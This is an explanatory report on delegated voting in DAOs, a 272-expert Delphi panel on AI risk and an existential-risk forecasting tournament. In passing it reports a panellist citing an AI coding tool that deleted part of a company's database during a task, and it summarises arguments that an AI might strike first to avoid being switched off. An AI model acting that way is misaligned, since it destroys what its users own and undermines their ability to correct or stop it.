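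A large bloc of votes in a DAO may belong to a trusted delegate or to someone who bought a lot of tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues counted the smallest number of token holders who together owned a majority of tokens, and the smallest number of delegates who together controlled a majority of votes. They also measured the share of votes held by "community delegates", who get no more than half of their votes from any single holder. These are some of their results for January 2023:

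| DAO | Holders with a majority of tokens | Delegates with a majority of votes | Votes held by community delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 94 | 19 | About half |
| Gitcoin | 42 | 10 | About half |
| Hop | 30 | 6 | About half |
| Uniswap | 30 | 11 | About 10% or less |
| Compound | 25 | 6 | About 10% or less |
| Fei | 7 | 12 | About 10% or less |

In 17 of the 21 DAOs they studied, fewer than ten delegates could decide any vote. In twelve, three or fewer could.

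Delegation could explain the fall from 30 holders to 11 delegates in Uniswap, but so could low registration. Before anyone can vote with Uniswap tokens, their holder must register them by naming a delegate, who can be the holder. Suppose one person has ten tokens and 90 people have one each. If only the large holder and nine others register, and all name themselves as delegates, the large holder controls ten of the 19 votes.

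The last column separates the two causes better. In Uniswap and Compound, delegates who mainly represented one large token holder, often themselves, held most of the votes, so the concentration came mostly from wealth. In ENS, Gitcoin and Hop, delegates with broader support held a much larger share of the votes.

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used data from September 2025 to compare the ten largest delegates with the ten largest direct voters in each of 48 DAOs. In a fifth of them, the delegates' combined share of voting power was more than five percentage points higher than the direct voters'. The gap was largest in Gitcoin, at 19.5 points, but negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation. Delegation clearly spread power out only in 0x, which was also the only one of these DAOs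 that let a holder divide votes among several delegates.

Newer counts for the largest DAOs are mixed. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) found that by June 2025 it took 16 delegates to control a majority of delegated votes in Uniswap and 13 in Compound, but only one in ENS. The ENS figure may partly reflect a difference in method, because Feichtinger and colleagues excluded accounts run by software, including one that held about 61% of all ENS tokens.

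Messias and Ide also point out that Tally, a popular website for choosing delegates, ranks them by voting power by default. Visible popularity of this kind led to herding in Li and Pournaras's simulations. Hall recommends against sorting delegates by the votes they already have.

These counts are all of accounts, and one person can control several that look independent, because most of the DAOs let people register anonymously. Delegates with different owners may not act independently either. In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied the largest voters in Uniswap between 2020 and 2022. Accounts affiliated with a16z, an early investor, received far more delegated votes than otherwise similar accounts. In eleven votes in which the firm took part, its affiliates opposed it only once. Bongaerts and colleagues suspect that the firm was creating an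 appearance of decentralisation. But the affiliates' voting with the firm doesn't prove that it controlled them, especially on proposals that most voters support.

### Measuring power that voters can take back

The number of votes a person holds can be a poor measure of her power. If three people hold five, four and two votes, any two of them form a majority, so all three are equally powerful. Standard measures such as the Banzhaf index count how often a voter could tip the result, assuming that others are equally likely to vote yes or no. Kling and colleagues found that this index and the similar Shapley index underestimated how often the Pirate Party delegates with many votes could decide a result. Members approved 71% of proposals on average, close to the two-thirds threshold, so delegates had more opportunities to tip the result than if members had been equally likely to vote yes or no.

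Weight itself is also uncertain when people can take their votes back. In LiquidFeedback, a member who votes directly on a proposal automatically suspends her delegation for that vote. Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, therefore measure a delegate's influence by the number of votes she can expect to cast if she votes. If everyone else votes directly with probability *v*, someone *d* steps away contributes (1 − *v*)^*d* of a vote on average. The expected weight is

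1 + the sum of (1 − *v*)^*d* over everyone whose delegation leads to her

For a delegate with 10,000 people behind her, the result depends heavily on how they are connected to her:

| Chance that each person votes directly | All 10,000 delegate to her directly | The 10,000 form a single chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,901 | 100 |
| 10% | 9,001 | 10 |
| 50% | 5,001 | 2 |

In a long chain, somebody near the end is likely to vote, casting all the votes passed down to them. Grossi and Nitsche conclude that letting delegates pass votes on helps to limit power, and that restricting this could backfire by encouraging people to delegate directly to famous figures.

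In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) prove that this expected weight is the only measure that satisfies a set of conditions they consider reasonable for delegation. It also gives sensible results when delegations form a loop. Suppose Ann and Ben delegate to each other and each votes directly half the time. If Ann votes, she casts her own vote and, half the time, Ben's as well, so her expected weight is 1.5. PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages, would give her a weight of 2 because it counts votes again each time they go round the loop.

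The table's reassuring figures depend on two assumptions that often fail. People who delegate may be the least likely to vote directly, in which case a popular delegate keeps almost all of her nominal weight. Real delegations also may not form long chains. In the DAOs that Messias and Ide studied, each delegation is a single step, and the most popular ENS delegate received delegations from 6,614 accounts. Nitsche helped develop LiquidFeedback, so he has an interest in arguing that its design limits power.

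Withdrawing votes is harder in some systems than in others. In Uniswap, a holder has to pay a transaction fee to change delegates. The Cardano blockchain publishes how many votes each delegate gains or loses in each five-day period. For one period in August 2026, DRepTalk's *Movers of the Epoch* shows one delegate's votes growing almost sevenfold, from 3.4 million to 23.7 million. The next-largest gain was 7.9 million votes, which increased a much larger delegate's total by only 2.6%.

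### Buying and renting votes

Since anyone can buy tokens, a rich outsider can take over a vote without persuading anybody. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, attackers bought enough tokens to win a vote and take the organisation's money. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) found that majority ownership of tokens changed in the days before 1,202 of 8,116 proposals, or 14.8%. These changes became much more frequent just before votes, which suggests some people bought tokens to vote.

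Some DAOs protect themselves by making voters lock up their tokens for up to four years, so that an attacker would lose money if a bad decision reduced the token's price. Pahari and colleagues found no successful purchase attack on any DAO with such a rule. But many holders did not want to lock up their tokens, so they gave them to intermediaries that lock them up, pass on the income and keep the votes. One intermediary, Convex, now controls 53% of the votes in the DAO Curve, and another, Aura, controls 65% in Balancer. Convex and Aura did not have to show good judgment to get these votes, because the holders gave them up for financial reasons.

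Delegation makes it possible to rent votes without buying tokens. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April 2025 someone paid about $10,000 on a platform called LobbyFi to use 19.3 million votes, and cast them for a candidate for an oversight committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. The renter had more votes than some of the DAO's established delegates but did not own the tokens, so would not have borne the loss if a bad decision had lowered their value.

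A security firm, blockful, later rented votes on LobbyFi in another Arbitrum election to show how easy vote buying was. In *Governance Security*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, one member put the price at 1.4 ether, a cryptocurrency. Some delegates defend such platforms because they make purchases visible, although this only works if buyers use the open market. In *DAO Discussion*, another thread on the forum, one team says this openness let voters see who had bought votes and for which candidate.

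Austgen and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, built a prototype of a secret system that pays people only if they vote as instructed. They prove that as voting power becomes more widely spread, bribery must happen on a larger scale to succeed. They consider their system a realistic future threat but not a current one, because power in today's DAOs is so concentrated. For now, a briber may need to persuade only a few large delegates.

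### Fake accounts and missing delegates

In a DAO, votes come from tokens, so opening extra accounts gives no additional votes, though it can hide how many votes one person controls. Where each person has one vote, as in the Pirate Party, every fake account adds a vote, and its creator can delegate all of these votes to one candidate. Checking identities prevents this but can reduce participation. The DAO Goldfinch requires identity checks, and holders have registered only 0.43% of its tokens to vote.

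The Pirate Party faced a similar conflict between checking votes and protecting privacy. The Liquid Democracy Journal quotes a 2007 warning on the party's wiki that liquid democracy would need a central record of who had voted, how and when. According to Shareable, members who wanted anonymity blocked attempts to make LiquidFeedback's results binding.

Delegates may also behave differently once they have power. Kling and colleagues found that members became more likely to approve proposals after attracting many delegations, although they had not been unusually likely to do so before. In their fitted model, the chance of a yes vote rises from 69% for a member with a voting weight of one to 76% for a weight of 100. They suggest that delegates felt pressure not to defeat a proposal on their own. Messias and Ide cite research on DAOs by Fang and co-authors, who found that people took part more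 after receiving delegations but also tended to follow the majority. Delegates who follow the majority add weight to the result without contributing an independent judgment.

Delegates who don't vote can also affect the outcome. DRepTalk's *Ikigai's ₳103,000 reimbursement goes unpaid for the third time* describes a Cardano proposal that failed in September 2026 although 129 delegates voted for it and five against. Supporters cast 98% of the yes and no votes by weight, but a payment needs support from 67% of delegates' voting power, and this one reached 65.2%. Two months later, DRepTalk reported that two delegates with a combined 601 million votes planned to step down on 30 November and abstain on most spending requests until then. People who had delegated their votes to them had to notice this and choose someone else if they wanted a say on those requests.

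Paying delegates might keep them active, but rewarding good judgment is difficult when nobody can check their answers. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) models delegates who care only about money and can pay to become better informed. If one answer looks more likely at the outset, no payment rule can guarantee that delegates at every level of effort do best by voting honestly. Rewarding only the winning side, and only if it is large enough, can encourage both effort and honesty. But delegates could also collect the reward by all agreeing to vote yes without studying the proposal.

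### Accuracy, and experts on AI risk

Most of these votes had no ground truth, because the Pirate Party was choosing policies and DAOs often decide whom to fund. Strnad suggests that for a DAO with purely economic aims, the right decision may be the one that maximises the price of its token. Researchers could measure this price, but it changes for many reasons, and nobody can observe what it would have been if the vote had gone the other way. The records are therefore good evidence of how power is distributed and how many people vote, but they provide almost no evidence of whether delegation improves decisions.

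No organisation appears to have used delegated voting to combine experts' judgments of AI risk. The nearest examples in Hall's talk are experiments by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which randomly chosen members of the public gave guidance on what chatbots should and should not say. These participants did not hold votes from people who trusted their judgment, and the questions were largely about values.

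A vote among a few hundred AI researchers would avoid some of the problems of DAOs. Each researcher could have one vote, so nobody could gain voting power by buying tokens, and the organiser could easily check identities. But a company with a stake in the result could pay researchers to delegate to someone it favoured, or expect its own employees to do so. Publishing the delegations would make suspicious blocs easier to spot, but would also let employers check whom their staff had chosen.

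## A Delphi panel of 272 experts on AI risk

The Delphi method, unlike delegated voting, has already been tried on AI risk on a large scale. Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts over three rounds between September and November 2025. They asked how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk might do within five years, who is most vulnerable to it and who is responsible for addressing it. They published the results in June 2026.

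### Recruitment and rounds

Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists by emailing people in a database they had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a sign-up form online and approaching others through professional networks. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The team could track responses only for the first two routes. It invited 826 experts through these, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists presumably came through the sign-up form and the networks, for which the response rate is unknown.

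The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% (nine people) at companies that build the most advanced AI.

Each expert chose the risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those. The number of self-declared experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, which means difficulty in explaining how AI systems reach their decisions. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and these are the definitions for two of them:

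| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

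The other areas included privacy, human rights and democracy. Catastrophes in these areas would include a total surveillance state and a worldwide collapse of democracy.

Experts divided their points twice for each risk, once under each of two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards specific to AI. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

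Between rounds, the researchers showed the experts histograms of the group's ratings and everyone's anonymous comments, with an AI-generated summary above them. Later questionnaires were pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, so experts had to change only the ones they had reconsidered. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

### What the panel estimated

Under business as usual, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity on the five-level scale:

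| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that could cause mass harm, by misuse or by accident, through abilities such as deception, weapons design or copying themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

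The severity score is the average of the levels, weighted by the points an expert gave to each. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert who gives 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the five levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), has a score of 2.55. Experts with very different views can have the same score. Someone who is certain of substantial harm scores 3, and so does someone who splits the points equally between negligible and catastrophic harm. The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful to anyone planning for the worst outcomes.

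The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts may be from the truth, because a shared mistake would affect every such sample. The first four intervals overlap so much that the order of those risks could easily be due to chance.

Estimates were lower for every risk under pragmatic mitigations. The chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities, 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, 11% for power centralisation and 7% for competitive dynamics. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10%, and no estimate fell below 5%.

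Saeri and colleagues point out that the estimates that fell by the most percentage points may have done so partly because they started higher. Comparing proportional falls removes some of this effect. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell by 58%, more than those for dangerous capabilities (44%) and power centralisation (39%). One panellist thought developers could easily ease the competition between them, for instance by jointly owning an insurance company and policing one another through it. Another called power centralisation especially persistent because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

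These falls are weak evidence of what safeguards would achieve. The researchers kept the description of the second scenario short to avoid anchoring people on a particular budget, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. The same experts also gave both sets of figures, so anyone who thought safeguards help at all had to give a lower second figure, and may not have thought hard about how much lower. One panellist noticed that the difference for overreliance on AI was about five points and wondered how much of it came from a preference for round numbers.

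### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study classes a risk as catastrophic, its top level of severity, if it causes more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or comparable harm in another area. A catastrophe can therefore involve few deaths. The financial threshold amounts to about $12 for each person alive, spread over five years. If the financial and death thresholds were equally serious, each death would be equivalent to a loss of $100,000, far below the value regulators in rich countries usually put on preventing a death.

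Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test with six experts, because the annual damage from some risks already exceeded that figure. As a result, a loss of $50 billion is too large for the fourth level and too small for the fifth. Saeri and colleagues also concede that the thresholds may not match across areas of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule over the world might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

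Some panellists thought AI had already passed even the higher threshold. They argued that $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and that AI-assisted cyberattacks and scams each cost the world more than that. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their $100 billion in lost pay would count as a catastrophe, even if most people were doing well.

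An expert who reads the scale this way should put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%, while one who has a million deaths in mind might give a much lower figure. If 15% of the experts on weapons and cyberattacks said 90% because of financial losses, and the other 85% said 9%, the average would be 21%, about what the panel reported, although no expert would believe that figure. The real mix of answers is unknown, because each expert gave one set of figures for all ten areas of harm. The panel's figure therefore can't be read as the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks will kill a million people.

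This also weakens the researchers' comparison with other industries. They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, and cite American guidelines on dam safety. The argument is convincing for events that kill a million people, but less so for $100 billion of losses from scams, which societies already tolerate to some extent.

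### Why the figures can't be added up

MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the probabilities of the 18 risks into one figure, because the categories overlap and the risks are linked. Adding 10% for each risk gives 180%, which is impossible as a probability. Treating the risks as independent gives 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, for the chance of at least one catastrophe, which is also wrong because it ignores the overlap and the links.

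For example, suppose a company rushes out an unsafe model to beat a rival, no regulator stops it, and a terrorist uses it to make a biological weapon. That one disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Several panellists commented that some of the 24 risks were mainly causes of others.

The chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the highest of the 24 estimates, if catastrophes always happened together, or close to 100% if they rarely did. The panel did not estimate how often they would coincide, so its figures can't narrow this range.

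The sum of these probabilities can be read as the average number of categories that would reach the catastrophic level by 2030. With at least 10% for 18 risks and at least 5% for the other six, that number is at least 2.1, though a single disaster could account for all of those categories.

### AI's share of the harm

These forecasts cover only five years, so people could in principle check them in autumn 2030, much sooner than estimates of extinction by 2100. But the questions have no rules for deciding whether a forecast was right, and for many of the risks it would be hard to agree on any.

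One difficulty is deciding what harm AI caused. A panellist asked whether the survey meant all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it, and gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The estimate is too high for some groups of patients, so they are less likely to receive transplants and more likely to die waiting. The harm looks large if the alternative is an accurate blood test, but that test is expensive, and the same patients might not have got it.

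Similar doubts apply to the estimates for climate change, inequality and political polarisation, which were serious problems before modern AI. One panellist chose environmental harm as a top concern because it was already severe and AI was making it worse. Experts who agreed about the future would still give different answers if some estimated the total harm and others only AI's contribution.

### How far did answers move between rounds?

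A Delphi panel should narrow disagreements that come from misunderstandings or from evidence that some experts had missed. Saeri and colleagues do not say in their text how far the average answers moved between rounds or whether the spread narrowed. The charts listed in MIT FutureTech's *Delphi findings* compare the two scenarios, not the rounds. The researchers have put the study's data online, but the published results alone do not show that the second and third rounds improved on a single survey.

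The written comments at least show that some people reconsidered. One expert on risks from groups of interacting AI systems raised a vulnerability rating from "minimally" to "highly" after reading what others had written about schools. Another raised several ratings, moving away from the group, because the rest of the panel seemed complacent. Others said they had read the comments and were keeping their answers.

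In the published excerpts, experts describe raising a rating in at least seven comments and lowering one in none. Nearly all of these comments concern vulnerability or responsibility, not the chance of catastrophe. This is only a hint that discussion pushed ratings up, because the researchers picked just three to five excerpts for each risk and the full data could easily contradict it.

Because the questionnaires were already filled in, an unchanged answer could come from an expert who thought carefully and kept the estimate, or from one who clicked through without reading. If sceptics were more likely to leave after the first or second round, the average would also rise without anyone changing their mind. A fair test would compare the first and third answers of the people who completed every round.

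### Reasons the estimates may be too high

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Letting them rate only their own fields may add to this, since people often choose to study a danger because they think it is serious. It also means that different groups rated different risks. If the 34 people who claimed expertise in environmental harm used the scale differently from the 120 who claimed it in dangerous capabilities, comparing the two averages would be misleading.

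One question avoided this problem by letting every expert choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each would have got 12.5%, so even the top choice got only about twice that. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Experts may worry more about familiar risks outside their field, or care about harms that the severity scale measures poorly.

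The study's headline figures are also means, which a few high answers can pull up. The researchers say that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is. One panellist put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, compared with a panel average of about 14%. Publishing medians beside the means would show how many of the 18 risks stay above 10% for a typical expert.

The five-level format may raise the figures too. Someone with no idea how much harm to expect could spread the points evenly and give catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's highest averages. People with firmer views may also be reluctant to give any level zero points. This could help explain why no risk fell below 5%, not even exposure to toxic content. One panellist thought toxic content could cause a catastrophe within five years only in combination with something else, such as widespread institutional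 collapse. The researchers did not test the effect of the format, but an organiser could do so by asking half of a panel directly for the probability of catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues defend their use of domain experts by saying that rating 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. They accept that domain experts may be less well calibrated, and that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe have produced far lower figures. They also say that the panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting sites, but this is weak support, because even a figure of 2% would be within a factor of ten of the panel's 20%. They cite a question on whether AI will cause a thousand deaths or $200 billion in losses, which has a much lower threshold for deaths than the panel's and a higher one for money.

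### Disagreements over facts, definitions and values

The panel mostly agreed on who was vulnerable and who was responsible. Users of AI and members of the public affected by it had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Companies that supply computing power and data were usually rated 2. The median responsibility ratings for developers of general-purpose AI, and for governments, regulators and standards bodies, were mostly 4 or 5.

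The study defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median, with a minimum share matching it exactly. The main text sets that share at more than 60% and the supplement at more than 50%, while the chart captions give only the 90% condition. For example, if 55% of experts chose 4, another 37% chose 3 or 5, and the rest chose 1 or 2, there would be consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's.

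Experts agreed most often at the top of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median vulnerability of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The scale may explain some of this, because anyone who would have given a rating above 5 had to choose 5.

Saeri and colleagues distinguish between disagreements that better evidence could settle and disagreements about values. They consider vulnerability largely a question of fact and responsibility largely a question of values. One panellist likened blaming regulators for AI risks to blaming judges for crimes. Another gave regulators more responsibility than private companies because regulators have the job of protecting the public. More data on AI accidents would probably not resolve their disagreement.

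The division is less clear in practice, because the study's definition of responsibility also includes ability and causal influence, which are matters of fact. One expert said the rest of the panel had overestimated how well developers of general-purpose AI can prevent misinformation, and would have given more responsibility to the companies that use the models in products. Evidence about the available technical methods could settle that disagreement.

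Panellists disagreed about vulnerability partly because they understood the word differently. One said governments cannot be vulnerable to governance failure because failing to govern is not a harm to them, while another thought that changes in political climate made AI governance bodies highly vulnerable to competition. A third said users suffer from security attacks but are not "exposed" to them, since attackers target the developers. Definitions and shared comments are supposed to clear up such confusion, but they had not done so in these cases.

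The survey failed more clearly on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could be harmed. The severity scale covered harm to people and institutions, so some panellists rated the suffering of AI systems, while others rated the damage people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems suffer. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and warned that low scores do not mean the experts thought the subject was unimportant.

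### How an organiser could steer the result

The organiser of a Delphi panel can influence its result at no extra cost through the choice of experts, the wording of the questions and the feedback between rounds. Nobody can profit by correcting the result, as traders can in a prediction market. The design used by Saeri and colleagues allowed this kind of influence, though nothing suggests that they exerted it deliberately.

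Choosing who sits on the panel is probably the most powerful way to shift its result. In the study, 84 people claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. If all 84 gave ratings and the average was 21%, adding 20 qualified volunteers who each said 60% would raise it to 28.5%. Adding 20 sceptics who each said 1% would lower it only to 17.2%. A campaign group could recruit the first 20 by sending an open sign-up form to its supporters. The entry requirements would keep out people without relevant experience, but they would not make the panel representative.

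Each rater has more influence on the average in a smaller group. Among 34 people, one who says 100% instead of 10% raises the average by 2.6 percentage points, enough to move a risk from 8% to above the 10% line. Among 163 people, the same exaggeration adds about half a point. Using the median would greatly reduce this influence.

The wording of the definitions can change the results even if the panel stays the same. If the researchers had kept the original threshold of $10 billion, more experts could have said that the catastrophe had already happened. If they had counted only deaths, the estimates for fraud and unemployment would probably have been much lower. They warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line. A headline count of the risks above that line is especially sensitive to such changes, because moving an estimate from 9.9% to 10.1%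 adds a whole risk to the count.

Feedback gives the organiser another chance to influence the answers. The summary of comments on AI systems pursuing their own goals began with "concerned experts" who predicted serious harm, and described the sceptics near the end. It could have been written in the opposite order without becoming false. Panellists paid attention to these summaries. One quoted the sceptics' argument that AI has no goals of its own and rejected it, citing a programming tool that had deleted part of a company's database while carrying out a task. The researchers reduced the danger of swaying panellists by showing the original comments below each summary, so that those with time could compare the two.

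An organiser could measure how much feedback affects a panel's estimates by dividing the panel at random, giving each half a different summary of the same comments, and comparing the halves' estimates. The organiser could also ask two people with opposing views on AI risk to write the summary together.

A sponsor may also be able to steer a panel. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's 188 authors work there. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence how the data were collected, analysed or reported. They also say that nobody with a competing interest designed the study or analysed the results, although some panellists may work for organisations with a stake in AI.

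Publishing the data makes some kinds of steering easier to detect. Outsiders can recalculate the results with medians, leave out one group of experts at a time, or check whether the people who dropped out had given lower estimates. But they can't learn how uninvited experts would have answered, or what the panel would have said if the survey had asked only about deaths.

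## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI

In a forecasting tournament, unlike a Delphi panel, the organiser checks the answers against what happens, if the outcome is known in time. The largest tournament on threats to humanity took place in 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by 2025. Its participants estimated a far lower risk of an AI catastrophe than the Delphi panel did, but they were answering a much narrower question.

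### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with dozens of shorter-run developments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which grew out of Tetlock's research, organised the forecasting. Sources disagree on how many participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in an overview written with the institute, but the overview's table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. Posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reverse these numbers, giving 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, which fits the table. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

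Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments. The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said the aim was to produce explanations that would persuade others to change their views in the right direction, and the institute offered prizes for good explanations. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say.

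A catastrophe in this tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population. Extinction meant a fall in the population below 5,000. These are the median estimates for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
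| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities by 2030 and the 0.35% here could both be right, despite the large gap, because the panel's top level of harm began at a million deaths, or at $100 billion in losses even with no deaths. The 21.5% is also a mean, while the 0.35% is a median.

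Everyone in the tournament used the same definitions, so the gap between the groups is real disagreement. The experts' estimate for catastrophe by 2100 is between five and six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times as high. The groups disagree much less about how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction. The experts' extinction estimate for 2100 is a quarter of their catastrophe estimate, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth of theirs.

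Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks.

The size of such small probabilities may depend heavily on how people were asked to state them. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed to a test in which members of the public who gave odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than those who gave percentages. An institute employee replied that the format probably had less effect on experts with settled views and superforecasters used to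 probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the public's effect would be a factor of a thousand, far more than the factor of eight between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction estimates for 2100.

### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they were offered money for persuading others. If both groups had averaged the odds from their two medians, giving each equal weight, they would have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 near 5%.

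According to Hadshar, participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also argued that humans would defend themselves and that AI might improve security as well as weaken it. Participants with higher estimates replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once, might strike first to avoid being switched off, and might use up resources people need without intending harm.

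They also disagreed about when very capable AI would arrive, but a survey after the tournament suggests that this explains only part of the gap. Among those who replied, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and AI experts put it at 2%, about nine times as high. The institute then asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had changed the world as much. The estimates rose to 1% and 6%, still a sixfold difference. For extinction by 2200, they were 3% and 7%. So superforecasters seem to expect that even very capable AI would take a long time to cause extinction, if it ever did.

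Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the deadlock persisted because participants looked for support for what they already thought. If they had weighed all the evidence carefully, they would have learned something from each other. The bias would be strongest on questions where they didn't risk being embarrassed by the result. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

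The same pattern has a more charitable explanation. Someone who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s will also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Such a belief doesn't explain the overestimates of other people's worry as easily, but spending time mostly with like-minded colleagues would produce them.

Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. One recalled dealing with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. A reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so a change in the experts' median could come from dropouts as easily as from persuasion.

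The choice of experts affects the result, as it does in a Delphi panel. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and concern about AI is common in it. A panel of AI researchers with no connection to the movement might have given a median well below 12%.

### The first 38 answers

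By 2025 enough questions had resolved to compare the groups' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three standard tests (of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

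| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because AI in general improved faster than people expected, and that would have raised all four. If they are counted as a single surprise, the evidence favors the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would make the experts' forecasts fit events about 65 times as well as the superforecasters'.

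The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In these examples the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

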